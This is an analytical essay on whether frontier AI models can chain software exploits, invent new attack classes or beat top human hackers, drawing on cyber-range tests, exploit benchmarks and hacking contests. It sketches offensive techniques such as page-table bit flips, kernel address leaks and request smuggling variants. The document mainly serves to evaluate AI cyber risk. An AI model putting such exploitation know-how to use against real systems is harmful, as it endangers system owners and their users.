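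A model that succeeds on one step is also more likely to succeed on the others, because some targets are easier than others. If a model can do all five steps on one target in ten and none of them on the rest, it succeeds 10 per cent of the time on each step and on the whole attack. Multiplying the five step rates together would give only 0.001 per cent.

Other dependencies make chains harder than the formula predicts, because the steps have to work together. A write that destroys data the next step needs is useless in the chain, even if it works by itself.

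### From two Firefox exploits to 181

Claude Opus 4.6 had found a set of flaws in the JavaScript engine of the Firefox 147 browser, and Mozilla fixed them all in the next version. Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 to turn these flaws into exploits, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, which succeeded 181 times. It also gained control of the processor's registers, an important step towards a full exploit, in 29 other attempts. The target was a test program that imitated the part of Firefox that runs web pages, but without the browser's process sandbox, so these exploits alone wouldn't have taken over an ordinary user's computer.

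If each model made 400 attempts, their success rates would be 0.5 and 45 per cent. If an exploit took five independent steps, the success rate per step would have risen from about 35 to 85 per cent. But the same totals could come from a model that went from poor to good at every step or from one that learned a single step it had almost always failed before. Anthropic ran and graded the experiment itself and doesn't describe the 181 exploits, so outsiders can't tell how many different routes the model found or whether any of them was new.

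Another of Anthropic's tests gives credit for partial progress. Each model gets one run at each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs, and Anthropic grades the worst crash it causes from 1, a basic crash, to 5, complete control over what the program does next. Opus 4.6 caused between 150 and 175 crashes at grade 1, about 100 at grade 2, one at grade 3 and none higher. Mythos Preview caused 595 at grades 1 and 2, more than twice as many as Opus 4.6, along with a handful at grades 3 and 4 and ten at grade 5. Small gains at each step of an attack, multiplied together, would produce this pattern, though ten cases are too few to rule out a single step that suddenly became possible.

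In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (June 2026), Xiao, Abbott and colleagues measured the first step separately from the rest. They gave Claude models 18 security patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine and 21 for the Windows kernel. The models first had to crash the unpatched software, which proves they have found the flaw, and then build an exploit. They had no internet access and, in the main test, three tries at each task.

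| Task | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox: crash the program (18 patches) | 11 | 14 |
| Firefox: run the attacker's own code | 2 | 8 |
| Windows: crash the system (21 patches) | 15 | 18 |
| Windows: gain full control from an ordinary account | 0 | 8 |

The two models were similarly good at causing crashes but differed widely on every later step. In several of the Windows tries, Opus 4.8 built one primitive for reading the kernel's memory and another for writing to it, and also found a leak of the kernel's address, but it couldn't combine them into a takeover. Multiplying its success rates on the separate pieces would have predicted some complete exploits, so joining the pieces must have been a difficult step of its own. Mythos Preview's improvement over Opus 4.8 included the ability to join them.

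The Windows flaws date from January and February 2026, after the knowledge cutoff of every model in the study, so the models can't have memorised exploits for them. Mythos Preview fully exploited one flaw that Microsoft had rated as unlikely to be exploitable. The eight Windows chains cost $15,700 altogether, which fits the view that the main change is in speed and price.

The checks that the exploits worked were good. For Firefox, an exploit had to read a random secret from outside the JavaScript sandbox and fail on the patched version. For Windows, the researchers recompiled each exploit and ran it from an ordinary account on a fresh machine, and a language model looked for cheating. But all the checkers were people who worked for Anthropic or software that ran on its models, and Xiao and colleagues don't describe the chains step by step, so other specialists can't judge whether the order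 of the steps was new.

### Chains against browsers and Linux

Mythos Preview's most striking chain is one of the hardest to assess because people helped build part of it. Carlini and colleagues report a browser exploit that joined four vulnerabilities and escaped both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's. Apparently the same exploit let a web page write directly to the operating system's kernel. The model found the primitives for reading and writing memory and joined them by itself, but Anthropic's staff then worked with it to add the sandbox escape and the step into the kernel.

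The exploit used a heap spray, which fills memory with copies of the attacker's data so that an imprecise attack is likely to hit one. The researchers call this a well-understood technique. They didn't publish the rest of the attack because the flaws were unpatched. In April they released only a hash, a short string computed from the exploit. The hash doesn't show how the exploit works, but Anthropic can later use it to prove it had the exploit at the time.

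They also report nearly a dozen chains against the Linux kernel, each joining two to four vulnerabilities. In one chain, Mythos Preview used one flaw to learn the kernel's randomised address, a second to read an important data structure and a third to write to memory that the kernel had already freed. These are standard steps, and their order is nearly fixed, because the write is useless until the attacker knows where to aim it. All the successful attacks started from an ordinary account on the machine. The model found many flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network, but it couldn't exploit any of them, even after several thousand scans.

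Two exploits for older Linux flaws are better evidence because Anthropic published how each one works. The researchers gave Mythos Preview 100 known flaws from 2024 and 2025. It chose 40 that looked exploitable and managed to exploit more than half of them, sometimes by also using a second flaw.

One of the published exploits began with a flaw that lets an attacker change single bits in a neighbouring page of memory. The model arranged for that page to hold a page table, in which the kernel records what each program may write to, and changed the bit that grants write permission. It could then alter a program that runs with an administrator's rights. Page tables had been a known target since at least 2015, when Google researchers took over a Linux machine by flipping bits in them through a hardware fault called Rowhammer.

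The other attack began with a flaw that reveals one byte of freed memory at a time. A Linux defence blocks such reads from most of the memory an attacker wants to read, which ruled out the usual way of finding an address the attack needed. The model worked out which kinds of memory the defence doesn't cover. One was the kernel's stack, its working record of the request in progress, which contained the address at the moment of each read. The model finished the attack with a second known flaw.

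This detour is the most inventive ordering of steps among the chains Anthropic has described. But the researchers don't claim that nobody had published it, and they warn that they aren't kernel developers and may have misunderstood parts of both exploits. Recombination is the lowest grade that explains either exploit. Recall is a greater concern here than with the Windows flaws, because developers had patched these Linux flaws more than a year earlier and the model sometimes referred to published walkthroughs of old ones.

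### Leaving the given route

*ExploitGym* shows that models sometimes take an easier route than the intended one. For each of its 898 tasks, a model receives a program, a description of a flaw and an input that triggers it, but not the patch. The model has to run code with privileges it shouldn't have and retrieve a secret string, called a flag. Mythos Preview captured 226 flags, 69 of them without using the intended flaw. GPT-5.5 captured 210, 90 of them without using the intended flaw.

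When the researchers read some of these runs, they found that the model had usually noticed a more powerful flaw while studying the assigned one, often in neighbouring code, and switched to it. Less often, it decided that the assigned flaw was unusable and searched for another by reading the source code or, occasionally, by fuzzing. Agents tested on the benchmark's predecessor, *CyberGym* (2025), had also triggered the wrong flaw, but by accident, whereas the later models switched on purpose.

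That is evidence against the simplest form of recombination, in which a model follows a recipe. The testers gave the models a starting point, and the models replaced it with a better one. But a route the testers didn't intend may still be familiar. *ExploitGym* notes that many of the programs are old versions and that a model may already know of other flaws in them, although the judge was supposed to reject runs that reproduced a public exploit. The 69 and 90 cases therefore mix search with recall, and nobody has published the proportions.

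The count depends on AI judges that decided whether each run used the intended flaw. On 58 runs that people had also labelled, a judge based on GPT-5.5 matched the human labels every time, and one based on Opus 4.6 matched them 56 times. In the other two runs, the Opus 4.6 judge mistook an unrelated flaw for the intended one. Anthropic ran the Mythos Preview tests and used only the Opus 4.6 judge, so the number of those runs that didn't use the intended flaw may be slightly higher than 69.

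Extra time to retry a task helps a model only if it can learn from its failures. When the researchers allowed six hours per task instead of two, Opus 4.6 stopped making progress after about 30 minutes, at roughly 15 successes, while Mythos Preview was still adding successes after two hours.

The best-documented chain in the paper is by GPT-5.4. It started with a five-line script that crashed only a debugging version of V8 and caused a harmless error in the ordinary one. Google's automated tests had reported the problem after the model's knowledge cutoff. GPT-5.4 worked out what the flaw depended on and found a way to trigger it in the ordinary version. It turned the flaw into a read past the end of an object, then into a read of any memory, and finally took control of the program. It had to discover by experiment how to get from one stage to the next with this flaw, but the stages are familiar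 from earlier browser exploits.

GPT-5.4's exploit failed when the researchers switched the standard defences back on. When they repeated every successful task with the defences on, Mythos Preview's successes fell from 157 to 45 and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21. The paper lists examples of how the surviving exploits got past the defences and cites earlier publications for most of the methods. This supports the recombination view, because the models could choose their own route without needing a new technique.

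### A network with a planted route

The longest chains in public tests are attacks on simulated company networks. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds these networks, which it calls cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and takes 32 steps to complete. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) lists the kinds of step: surveying the network, exploiting flaws, stealing credentials, moving between machines, reverse engineering programs and finally copying data from a protected database.

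AISI explains that experts placed the vulnerabilities in these ranges and arranged them into sequences. A model that finishes the range has therefore shown that it can find and follow a long route, not that it can devise one. In April 2026, according to AISI, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

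If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model would need a 96.3 per cent success rate on each step to finish 3 attempts in 10, and 98.4 per cent to finish 6 in 10. A gain of about two percentage points per step would therefore double the number of completed attacks. But each version made only ten attempts, so the doubling might be due to chance.

The steps aren't equally hard. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) describes a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment in just seven steps. The newer Mythos Preview finished it in only 3 of 10 attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports that the earlier version got stuck in the ordinary computer network before it reached the industrial machinery.

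The same article puts Mythos Preview's success rate on single expert-level hacking challenges at 73 per cent. At that rate, the model would complete four in a row 28 per cent of the time, which is close to its April result on The Last Ones. A few hard steps among many easy ones could therefore account for most of its failures, so the count of 32 steps is a poor measure of the attack's difficulty.

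### A network without one

On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a harder range for which it had not planned an attack route. AISI and the security company SpecterOps spent five months building and securing the network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that models were given only the objective of gaining administrative control of the Windows systems in a fictional company's research division. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

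Long runs with many retries could produce 23 successes out of 23, as long as the model can get past each obstacle at least occasionally. Without retries, a few independent steps with moderate success rates wouldn't produce that result. The median run lasted 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra, which left plenty of time to try again. GPT-5.6 Sol probably met at least one obstacle that it didn't get past by retrying.

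The models must have worked out the order of the steps themselves, because AISI had planned none. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes AISI as saying that the models found attack paths "that we did not intentionally place". One of these relied on a router that AISI had misconfigured by mistake, which let the models fake connections from inside the network and reach the protected servers without first breaking into the outer machines. Finding this path took useful search beyond the expected route, much like the detours in *ExploitGym*, but the path also made the test easier than AISI had intended.

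Zero Energy was easier than a real target in other ways. Its machines had automated protection, but no people or AI systems responded to the attack. AISI had turned off a group of Windows protections, including one for stored credentials, because they didn't work well in the simulation.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives the result some support from a separate set of tasks, which use current commercial software and hardware and have no planted vulnerability or set path. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14 per cent of the easy tasks, and GPT-6 Astra solved 63 per cent. The improvement therefore wasn't confined to AISI's network or dependent on its faulty router.

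The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as saying that the two Astra models "autonomously conducted original and experimental security research". AISI says it had never seen this behaviour before. The models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned from different systems and built their own tools. A model that works this way could discover a step it has never read about. But research that AISI calls "original" may still rely on published steps, since a route can surprise the builders of a network and still consist of techniques that other specialists know.

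## Has any model invented a new kind of attack?

AISI called the Astra models' research on Zero Energy original, but it ended in the kind of network break-in people have carried out for decades. To invent a new kind of attack, someone has to show that attackers can exploit something almost everyone had assumed was safe. People have done this only occasionally, usually with the help of older ideas.

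### What human inventions looked like

By 2007, many computers blocked code that an attacker had placed in memory from running. Attackers could still make a program call functions it already contained, a method that a researcher known as Solar Designer published in 1997. Defenders hoped to limit the damage by removing dangerous functions. Hovav Shacham then showed that attackers don't need whole functions. A large program contains thousands of tiny fragments that each do something small and then return to an address, so an attacker who controls the addresses can string the fragments together, a technique called return-oriented programming. Sebastian Krahmer had used such fragments in exploits in 2005. Shacham added the idea that they amount to a complete programming language, so removing functions couldn't stop the attack.

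Rowhammer attacks came from the discovery of a hardware fault. In 2014 Yoongu Kim and colleagues showed that repeatedly reading one row of a memory chip can flip bits in neighbouring rows. The next year, Mark Seaborn and Thomas Dullien at Google attacked page tables by filling a machine's memory with them, so that a flip was likely to hit one. Two Princeton researchers had used random bit flips to break out of Java's protections in 2003, but they had to heat the chip with a lamp. They lacked the idea that a program could cause the flips itself by reading memory.

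Paul Kocher and colleagues published the Spectre attack in January 2018, and Jann Horn of Google had found it independently. Processors had long saved time by guessing which instructions would come next, and attackers had long recovered secrets by timing a processor's cache, its small store of recently used data. In Spectre, an attacker trains the processor to guess wrongly and recovers secrets from the traces this leaves in the cache. Designers had thought wrong guesses were harmless because the processor throws the results away.

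Chaim Linhart and colleagues described HTTP request smuggling in 2005. Many websites have a front-end server that receives visitors' requests and passes them to a back-end server over a shared connection. If the two servers place the end of a request at different points, an attacker can add text to the start of the next visitor's request. Thomas Ptacek and Timothy Newsham had used similar mismatches in 1998 to slip traffic past network monitors.

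Each of these inventions combined published parts with an idea that nearly everyone had missed, so a model's attack that does the same also counts as new.

### How often new kinds of attack appear

The best public record of new attacks covers web security. According to PortSwigger's *Top 10 Web Hacking Techniques*, specialists have chosen the year's most innovative techniques since 2006, with a break after 2015. PortSwigger, which makes software for testing websites, revived the list in 2017. Kettle's *Top 10 web hacking techniques of 2024* reports that researchers nominated 121 pieces of work for that year, and that 103 remained after he removed those that were out of scope or not innovative. The 2025 list received 63 nominations.

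Kettle's *Top 10 web hacking techniques of 2025* shows that most of the year's winners built on older techniques. The top entry adapts a method from SQL injection, an old attack on databases, to the software that assembles web pages. The runner-up turns a niche way of leaking data into a general one. Judging by Kettle's descriptions, none of the ten attacked a target that nobody had attacked before. If even one nomination in a hundred did, web security would gain slightly less than one new class of attack a year.

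People also use "class" more loosely. The security newsletter tl;dr sec credits a single 2025 talk by Kettle with several new classes of request smuggling. New classes in this sense are common, but they are subdivisions of a kind of attack that dates from 2005.

Kettle credits all ten 2025 winners to people. This doesn't rule out help from models, since researchers don't have to mention it.

### New bugs of familiar kinds

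The year's best-known AI discoveries were mostly new vulnerabilities rather than new kinds of attack. An AI tool took about an hour to find Copy Fail, a flaw that gives an ordinary Linux user full control of the machine, but daily.dev puts it in the same class as Dirty Pipe, a flaw from 2022. Volz and Freedman, in *AI helps find major security bug in Java*, report that Calif used OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber to find a flaw that could let attackers into sensitive systems remotely. They call the bug critical but don't say it is a new kind.

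PHP2Shell also involved a new exploit. As many as 70 per cent of websites use the programming language PHP, and specialists had thought its memory-handling flaws were extremely hard to exploit. Freedom Bunker's *AI Discovers Critical Security Flaw Affecting Technology Behind 70% Of All Websites* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal article, says that Ryan Austin of Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol to build attacks that took over some servers in seconds. However, attackers have for decades corrupted programs' memory to run their own code.

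The July attack on Hugging Face relied on ordinary weaknesses too. SC Media's *Why human-speed defense has failed* lists unsafe data processing, overly broad access and long-lived credentials, and argues that the agents' advantage was that they could keep going through thousands of failures.

Human testers were looking for "semantic logic flaws", in which a program works as written but relies on a false assumption, long before language models existed. Cognyte's *A First AI-Generated Zero-Day Exploit Detected in the Wild* calls these flaws a new vulnerability class because language models can work out what a programmer intended. Models may find more of them, but that doesn't make the class new.

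*Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, in The Next Web, quotes Mozilla's developers as saying that an elite human researcher could have found every bug they had seen from Mythos Preview. SecurityWeek reports that Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, also doubted that future models would find new forms of vulnerability that "defy our current comprehension". Even if Holley is right, a model could still invent a new class of attack comparable to Spectre, which other specialists understood once they had read about it.

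### Ten techniques that OpenAI has kept secret

OpenAI has made a stronger claim about techniques. Its *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published on 4 November 2026, describes AI agents that found flaws in the Linux kernel, built exploits and wrote patches. In one run they exploited 948 different flaws, each of which gave an ordinary account administrator access. ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel* identifies the model as GPT-6 Cyber.

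OpenAI's researchers examined a sample of 166 exploits and counted ten techniques that they had never seen, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026). The outside specialists in kernel exploitation they consulted hadn't seen them either. The AI agents worked with little guidance, though people reviewed the exploits afterwards.

The specialists' opinion is better evidence than OpenAI's claim alone. But they can only say that the techniques were new to them, and OpenAI withheld the details for safety reasons, so nobody else can look for precedents. The word "technique" is also vague. In kernel exploitation it might mean a new data structure to overwrite, or a method as general as return-oriented programming.

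If the claim is right, the model went beyond what people had published and found new techniques. They aren't a new class of attack, because using a kernel flaw to gain administrator rights is a very old approach. The public claims about the Claude models are more modest, since Anthropic described Mythos Preview's exploits in terms of known techniques.

### An attack idea that came from a model

The strongest candidate for a new class of attack comes from *Can AI do novel security research?* (Kettle, 2026). James Kettle, PortSwigger's director of research, built a system called the HTTP Terminator to invent and test request smuggling attacks. He chose the subject because he has studied it for four years and would recognise an idea that was already public.

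When Kettle simply asked for new attacks, the model mostly gave him old ones, many apparently from his own publications. He then split 138 technical standards for the web and email into about 15,000 fragments of one to three sentences, and had the model work from one fragment at a time, which produced 30,000 different ideas. A program tried them on websites whose owners allow such testing, and checked whether each one changed the response to a separate, ordinary request. Kettle's short summary, PortSwigger's *Can AI Do Novel Research?* (2026), reports about 700 vulnerable systems.

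One fragment mentioned a label that servers put on responses when they send a file in pieces. The model suggested putting the label on a request, where it doesn't belong. Kettle writes that he would never have paid much attention to that line of the standard. The model's elaborate version of the attack failed everywhere, but a simpler one worked on more than 200 websites, including a bank's.

Kettle then gave the model the results and asked it to explain them and look for consequences beyond request smuggling. The model wrote that the rule for this label was intended for responses, and that a server using the same code to read requests and responses would wrongly apply it to requests too. In some runs it generalized this to "any response-processing feature could be exploited by a request". Kettle named this Shared-Parser Confusion. It can let attackers reach code that was never meant to handle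 visitors' requests.

The model supplied the general idea, as Shacham and Kocher did for their inventions. But Kettle chose the field, built the tests and wrote the prompts, including one that told the model it wasn't thinking big enough. He also recognised which of its remarks mattered, partly because the idea explained odd server behaviour he had noticed before. He thinks neither he nor the system would have made the discovery alone.

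Kettle searched for earlier work and found a partial precedent, an attack by the researcher Orange Tsai on the Apache web server, which Tsai hadn't extended to other servers. Kettle calls Shared-Parser Confusion "a genuinely new class of vulnerability" in his short summary, but uses the more cautious "novel attack concept" in the full paper. The cautious wording fits the evidence better. The attacks he demonstrates with Shared-Parser Confusion are still request smuggling, so "new technique" is the lowest grade that explains them. It would become a new class if researchers used other response features to attack several kinds of server in ways unrelated to smuggling, and Kettle expects many such attacks.

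He is also judging his own system, and his employer sells security software. PentesterLab (2026), which trains security testers, calls the resulting research good but thinks the bigger lesson is how he works with a model.

An agent came up with a smaller invention with less human help. Attackers who use request smuggling to steal other visitors' responses often fail, because the back-end sends two responses at once and the front-end detects the extra data and resets the connection. The only known remedy was to send a huge number of requests very quickly. Kettle had an agent propose sixteen alternatives, which other agents and code tested on every target. The one that worked left the hidden request unfinished, so the back-end didn't answer it until another visitor's request arrived.

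If Kettle is right that nobody had published this method, the agent used a technique from outside the human record. By a strict standard, the technique might count as a recombination, because attackers have long sent unfinished requests to keep servers waiting. But return-oriented programming would then count as one too, since Krahmer was already reusing fragments of code before Shacham's work.

### Could a model find an idea that Kettle had kept private?

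Kettle also tested models on a technique that he had invented but never published. It helps researchers find out which parts of a request, if any, a front-end changes before passing it on. Back-ends usually reject headers above a certain length, so a researcher can measure the longest header the back-end accepts to tell when the front-end has made certain characters longer.

The best OpenAI and Anthropic models available at the time never proposed this when he asked a general question about detecting changes. He raised the success rate to 5 per cent by narrowing the question and ruling out one common answer. When he also mentioned, as a hint, the older technique that had inspired him, the rate fell back to zero because the models focused on the fact that that technique measured time. Shortly before publication, he tried newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, and the same hint raised the success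 rate to 30 per cent.

This test is cleaner than most because the models can't have read the answer in Kettle's work. But it is also easier, since Kettle knew there was an answer and wrote questions that pointed towards it. Someone without that knowledge could make up for a low success rate by asking repeatedly. At 5 per cent per try, 45 tries would produce the idea at least once about 90 per cent of the time, but the person or a program would still have to pick it out from the failures. The HTTP Terminator works this way, using a reliable test to sort through a great many ideas.

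### How much the shortage of cases shows

So far there is one partial candidate for a new class. How much that counts against the models depends on how many new classes we should have expected. Suppose the world's researchers produce $\lambda$ new classes a year, and models have done $r$ times as much research as those people for $T$ years. If the models were equally inventive for the same amount of research, and discoveries came at random, the chance that they would have produced none is

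$$e^{-\lambda r T}.$$

If human research produces one new class of attack a year, and models have matched all of that research for the eight months since April 2026, there is a 51 per cent chance that they would have found no new class. If they had done ten times as much research, the chance would be about 0.1 per cent. Most of the models' work in those months had a narrower aim, so the thousands of bugs they found may not mean that they did closer to ten times as much of this research. OpenAI's agents had to produce working exploits for particular flaws and had no reason to look for a general principle, whereas Kettle asked for one and got it.

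A new class of attack might also exist without the public knowing. Horn told processor makers about Spectre in June 2017, seven months before anyone published it. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so a similar discovery made with it could still be secret in December. Other researchers may be slow to see that a published idea matters, as with request smuggling, which got little attention until Kettle revived it in 2019. Even PortSwigger's list for 2026 may leave out Shared-Parser Confusion, because Kettle helps run the list and normally excludes his own work.

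## Do the models outperform the best human specialists?

Most good hackers never invent a new kind of attack, so a model could hack better than anyone it learned from without inventing one either. Whether a comparison with humans can show that a model is this skilled depends on which humans take part.

A model can beat the average professional without contradicting the ceiling argument, because its training text includes work by people far better than average. If it beats the best individual, it has broken the skill ceiling. Beating everything specialists have published would be even harder, since no one person has mastered all of it.

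A total score can hide these differences. Suppose that specialists in browsers, kernels and cryptography each score 90 points in their own field and 20 in each of the other two, for a total of 130. A model that scores 70 in every field totals 210 and beats all three, even though a specialist outscores it in each field. Speed can also raise a total when time is short. The hardest problem a model solves matters more for the ceiling than how many problems it solves or how cheaply.

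### Ten professionals on a live network

The most realistic comparison is *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025). Penetration testers attack organisations' systems with permission and report the flaws. The researchers paid ten of them $2,000 each to attack a university network of about 8,000 machines. Several AI agents attacked the same network, including ARTEMIS, the researchers' own harness, in which a supervising model directs others that work in parallel.

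Each finding scored $W + D + E$ points, where $W$ is its severity (from 1 to 8), $D$ is how hard it was to detect and $E$ is how hard it was to exploit. A flaw that a tester confirmed but didn't exploit scored only $W + D - 0.2E$. The table shows the top four entrants and the cheaper of two versions of ARTEMIS.

| Entrant | Findings submitted | Valid | Severity points | Complexity points | Total |
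|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 13 | 100% | 44 | 67.4 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, several models | 11 | 82% | 54 | 41.2 | 95.2 |
| Second human | 8 | 100% | 45 | 45.0 | 90.0 |
| Third human | 13 | 100% | 64 | 21.8 | 85.8 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 only | 11 | 55% | 29 | 24.2 | 53.2 |

ARTEMIS finished ahead of nine of the ten professionals, but its lead over the second-best human was so small that one more serious finding from that person would have reversed it. On complexity, the part of the score closest to skill, ARTEMIS came third, and the best human scored about 64 per cent more. That gap is hard to interpret because the best human had done a lot of reconnaissance before the test began.

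Lin and colleagues emphasise that ARTEMIS can cost $18 an hour, against $60 for a professional. But the $18 version, which used only GPT-5, came seventh out of 15 in this test. The version that came second, and was nearly as good as the best human, cost $59 an hour, almost as much as a professional.

The agent and the people also missed different flaws. Eight of the ten people found a way to take over Windows machines through a graphical remote-control page. ARTEMIS, which worked from the command line, reported minor faults in the same system and found the serious flaw only after the researchers gave it hints. Both versions of ARTEMIS broke into an old server that every human missed. The people gave up on the server because modern browsers refused to open its page, while ARTEMIS used a command-line tool that could skip the browser's security check. This is a routine trick, so ARTEMIS's success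 here didn't depend on knowledge that was out of the professionals' reach.

The human specialists had only ten hours, whereas most penetration tests last one to two weeks. The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved actions they would normally have blocked. Lin and colleagues say their sample was too small for meaningful statistical tests. The agents used models from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better.

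### Hacking contests

In capture-the-flag contests, teams find secret strings hidden in prepared security challenges. These contests provide far more human results than Lin and colleagues could collect, but a team's rank depends heavily on who enters and which challenges the organisers choose.

*Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) reports the results of entering AI agents in two contests in March 2025. In the first, the best agent solved 19 of 20 challenges and came 20th, which put it in the top 5 per cent of the 403 registered teams but only in the top 13 per cent of the 158 teams that solved anything. The organisers had set the difficulty so that one of their own agents would solve about half the challenges, and had chosen challenges that needed no contact with other machines. A week later, the agent that had come 20th entered a broader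 contest, where about two thirds of the challenges required such contact. It solved 20 of 62 and came 859th.

NeuroGrid, a three-day contest held in November 2025, allowed a larger comparison. According to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* (2026), 958 human-only teams and 120 teams of AI agents under human supervision attempted the same 36 challenges. Overall, the AI teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of the human-only teams, but among the top 5 per cent of teams the ratio fell to 1.69. The AI teams' advantage was largest on challenges of medium difficulty, and three of the 36 challenges were not solved by any AI team.

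One human team solved every challenge, while the best AI team solved 32, according to Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (2026). The best AI teams worked three to four times faster. *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (2026), by the makers of the agent that won the AI prize, reports that the agent matched human speed "but not human strategic reasoning".

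The human victory is weaker evidence than it looks, because there were so many more human teams. If the two kinds of team had been equally good, the best one would have been human with a probability of

$$\frac{958}{958+120} \approx 89\%.$$

The three challenges that no AI team solved are better evidence that the top humans were ahead. But many of the AI teams probably used the same few models, so they would have tended to fail on the same challenges.

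The results from 2026 are mixed, and the rankings mean little without knowing who the humans were:

- Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, tested 12 combinations of agent and Claude model on 17 new challenges at a university contest. The best would have come second, at a cost of $96 and with about a fifth of the total running time. But of the 41 contestants in the study, 34 were undergraduates and 17 had never entered such a contest.
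- At Codegate, a leading international contest held in Seoul in July, the Japanese team BunkyoWesterns won and an autonomous "AI Hacker" took part as a guest, according to The Korea Times' *Mind against machine* (2026). The agent finished 18th, as 유 (2026), in *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직*, reports. Only 20 teams had qualified for that final, according to 박 (2026), in *88개국 3333명 참가 '코드게이트 2026' 성료…韓 2·3위 차지*, so the agent came near the bottom of a very strong field.
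- At BSidesSF, a contest with 688 teams, a system that ran several models against each challenge took first place. Shapira (2026), in *From mayhem to multi-agent hackers*, points out that 16 teams finished with full marks. The contest was too easy to show which of them was best.

Results from people working without AI are also becoming harder to obtain. 유 attributes victory at Codegate partly to strategies for combining AI models, so the agent probably lost to people who used AI themselves. 이 reports in *韓 화이트해커, 데프콘 CTF 34에서 2위·3위 달성…2022년 이후 최고 성적 기록* that DEF CON, the most prestigious contest, penalised teams in its 2026 qualifying round for solving challenges with AI alone but allowed unrestricted AI use in the final. In another 2026 contest, 17 of the top 25 teams used agents.

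A person and a model working together won't necessarily score higher than the model would alone. In Tang and colleagues' study, many of the students had an AI assistant, and their vague instructions often limited it more than its own reasoning did. The agents that worked alone avoided this problem.

### A contest in which the model beat everyone

Competitive programming shows that a model can beat the best humans at difficult technical work. In July 2026, an OpenAI system played an exhibition match against the finalists of the AtCoder World Tour Finals, some of the strongest competitive programmers in the world. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* reports that the system solved all five problems, including two that no human solved, and scored 8,300 points, while the best human scored 4,300. OpenAI sponsored the event, but its system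 had no internet access and the problems were unusually hard even for this contest.

The system worked for about three hours on one problem before solving it, so speed alone doesn't explain this victory. But AtCoder's problems are self-contained puzzles whose answers a program can check immediately, while a hacker often has to work out how an unfamiliar system behaves and decide which part of it to attack. The result shows that a model can surpass the best human specialists in a neighbouring field, but not that one has done so in hacking.

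It also shows how quickly a human baseline can go out of date. Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said that six months earlier the company couldn't have solved most of these problems. All the hacking contests described here took place before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

### Where Mythos Preview ranks among exploit writers

Lee and Brumley didn't test human specialists on V8 exploitation under the same conditions as the models, so ranking the models against people depends on expert judgement. In Bugcrowd's announcement, Brumley compares Mythos Preview to a well-trained exploitation specialist. He considers it better than most security researchers who attempt this kind of target, but "not yet at the level of the very best human experts", especially those who know V8 deeply.

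Brumley is well qualified to judge, though his company benefits if models look impressive but in need of more training. The scores are consistent with his ranking. Mythos Preview fully exploited about half of the 41 flaws, and people have probably exploited all of them. But this compares one model with everyone who has ever attacked those flaws, and few individuals could have matched the model's total. On one flaw, it carried out a plan that two leading specialists had dismissed. It may therefore be better than the best humans at particular exploits but still be behind them overall.

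### The dispute over Mythos Preview

Critics who say Mythos Preview's abilities are overstated mostly compare it with other models. Many cite Fort's tests of cheaper models, but those tests didn't show that such models could build the exploits. The hacker known as LiveOverflow found that small models could catch up if he ran them several times, but he didn't count false alarms.

Other critics point out that GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on many security benchmarks, but many of those benchmarks test general hacking or known flaws rather than the search for new ones. XBOW, a company that builds AI penetration testers, found Mythos Preview substantially better than GPT-5.5 at spotting flaws in websites from source code alone. XBOW still thought the cheaper GPT-5.5 was probably the better choice for most work.

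If these critics were entirely right, Mythos Preview would stand out less from other models, but it could still hack better than most people. A cheap model that matched a specialist would weaken the ceiling argument more than an expensive one would.

The test on cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, comes closer to a comparison with human work. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, expected Mythos Preview to find a long list of flaws, but it found one, of low severity. He called the publicity around the model "an amazingly successful marketing stunt". The model's defenders reply that people and AI tools had already searched cURL very thoroughly, and that it gives attackers far fewer openings than a browser does. Mythos Preview found 271 of the 423 security bugs that Firefox's developers fixed in April 2026.

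The two results are compatible. If an elite researcher could have found all the Firefox bugs, as Mozilla's developers believe, the model's advantage was the amount of code it could examine. That advantage is large in a program with a lot of unexamined code and small in one like cURL. The evidence supports Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview is a major advance over earlier models, but it doesn't show that the model can find flaws that the best human researchers can't.

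### What the human scores leave out

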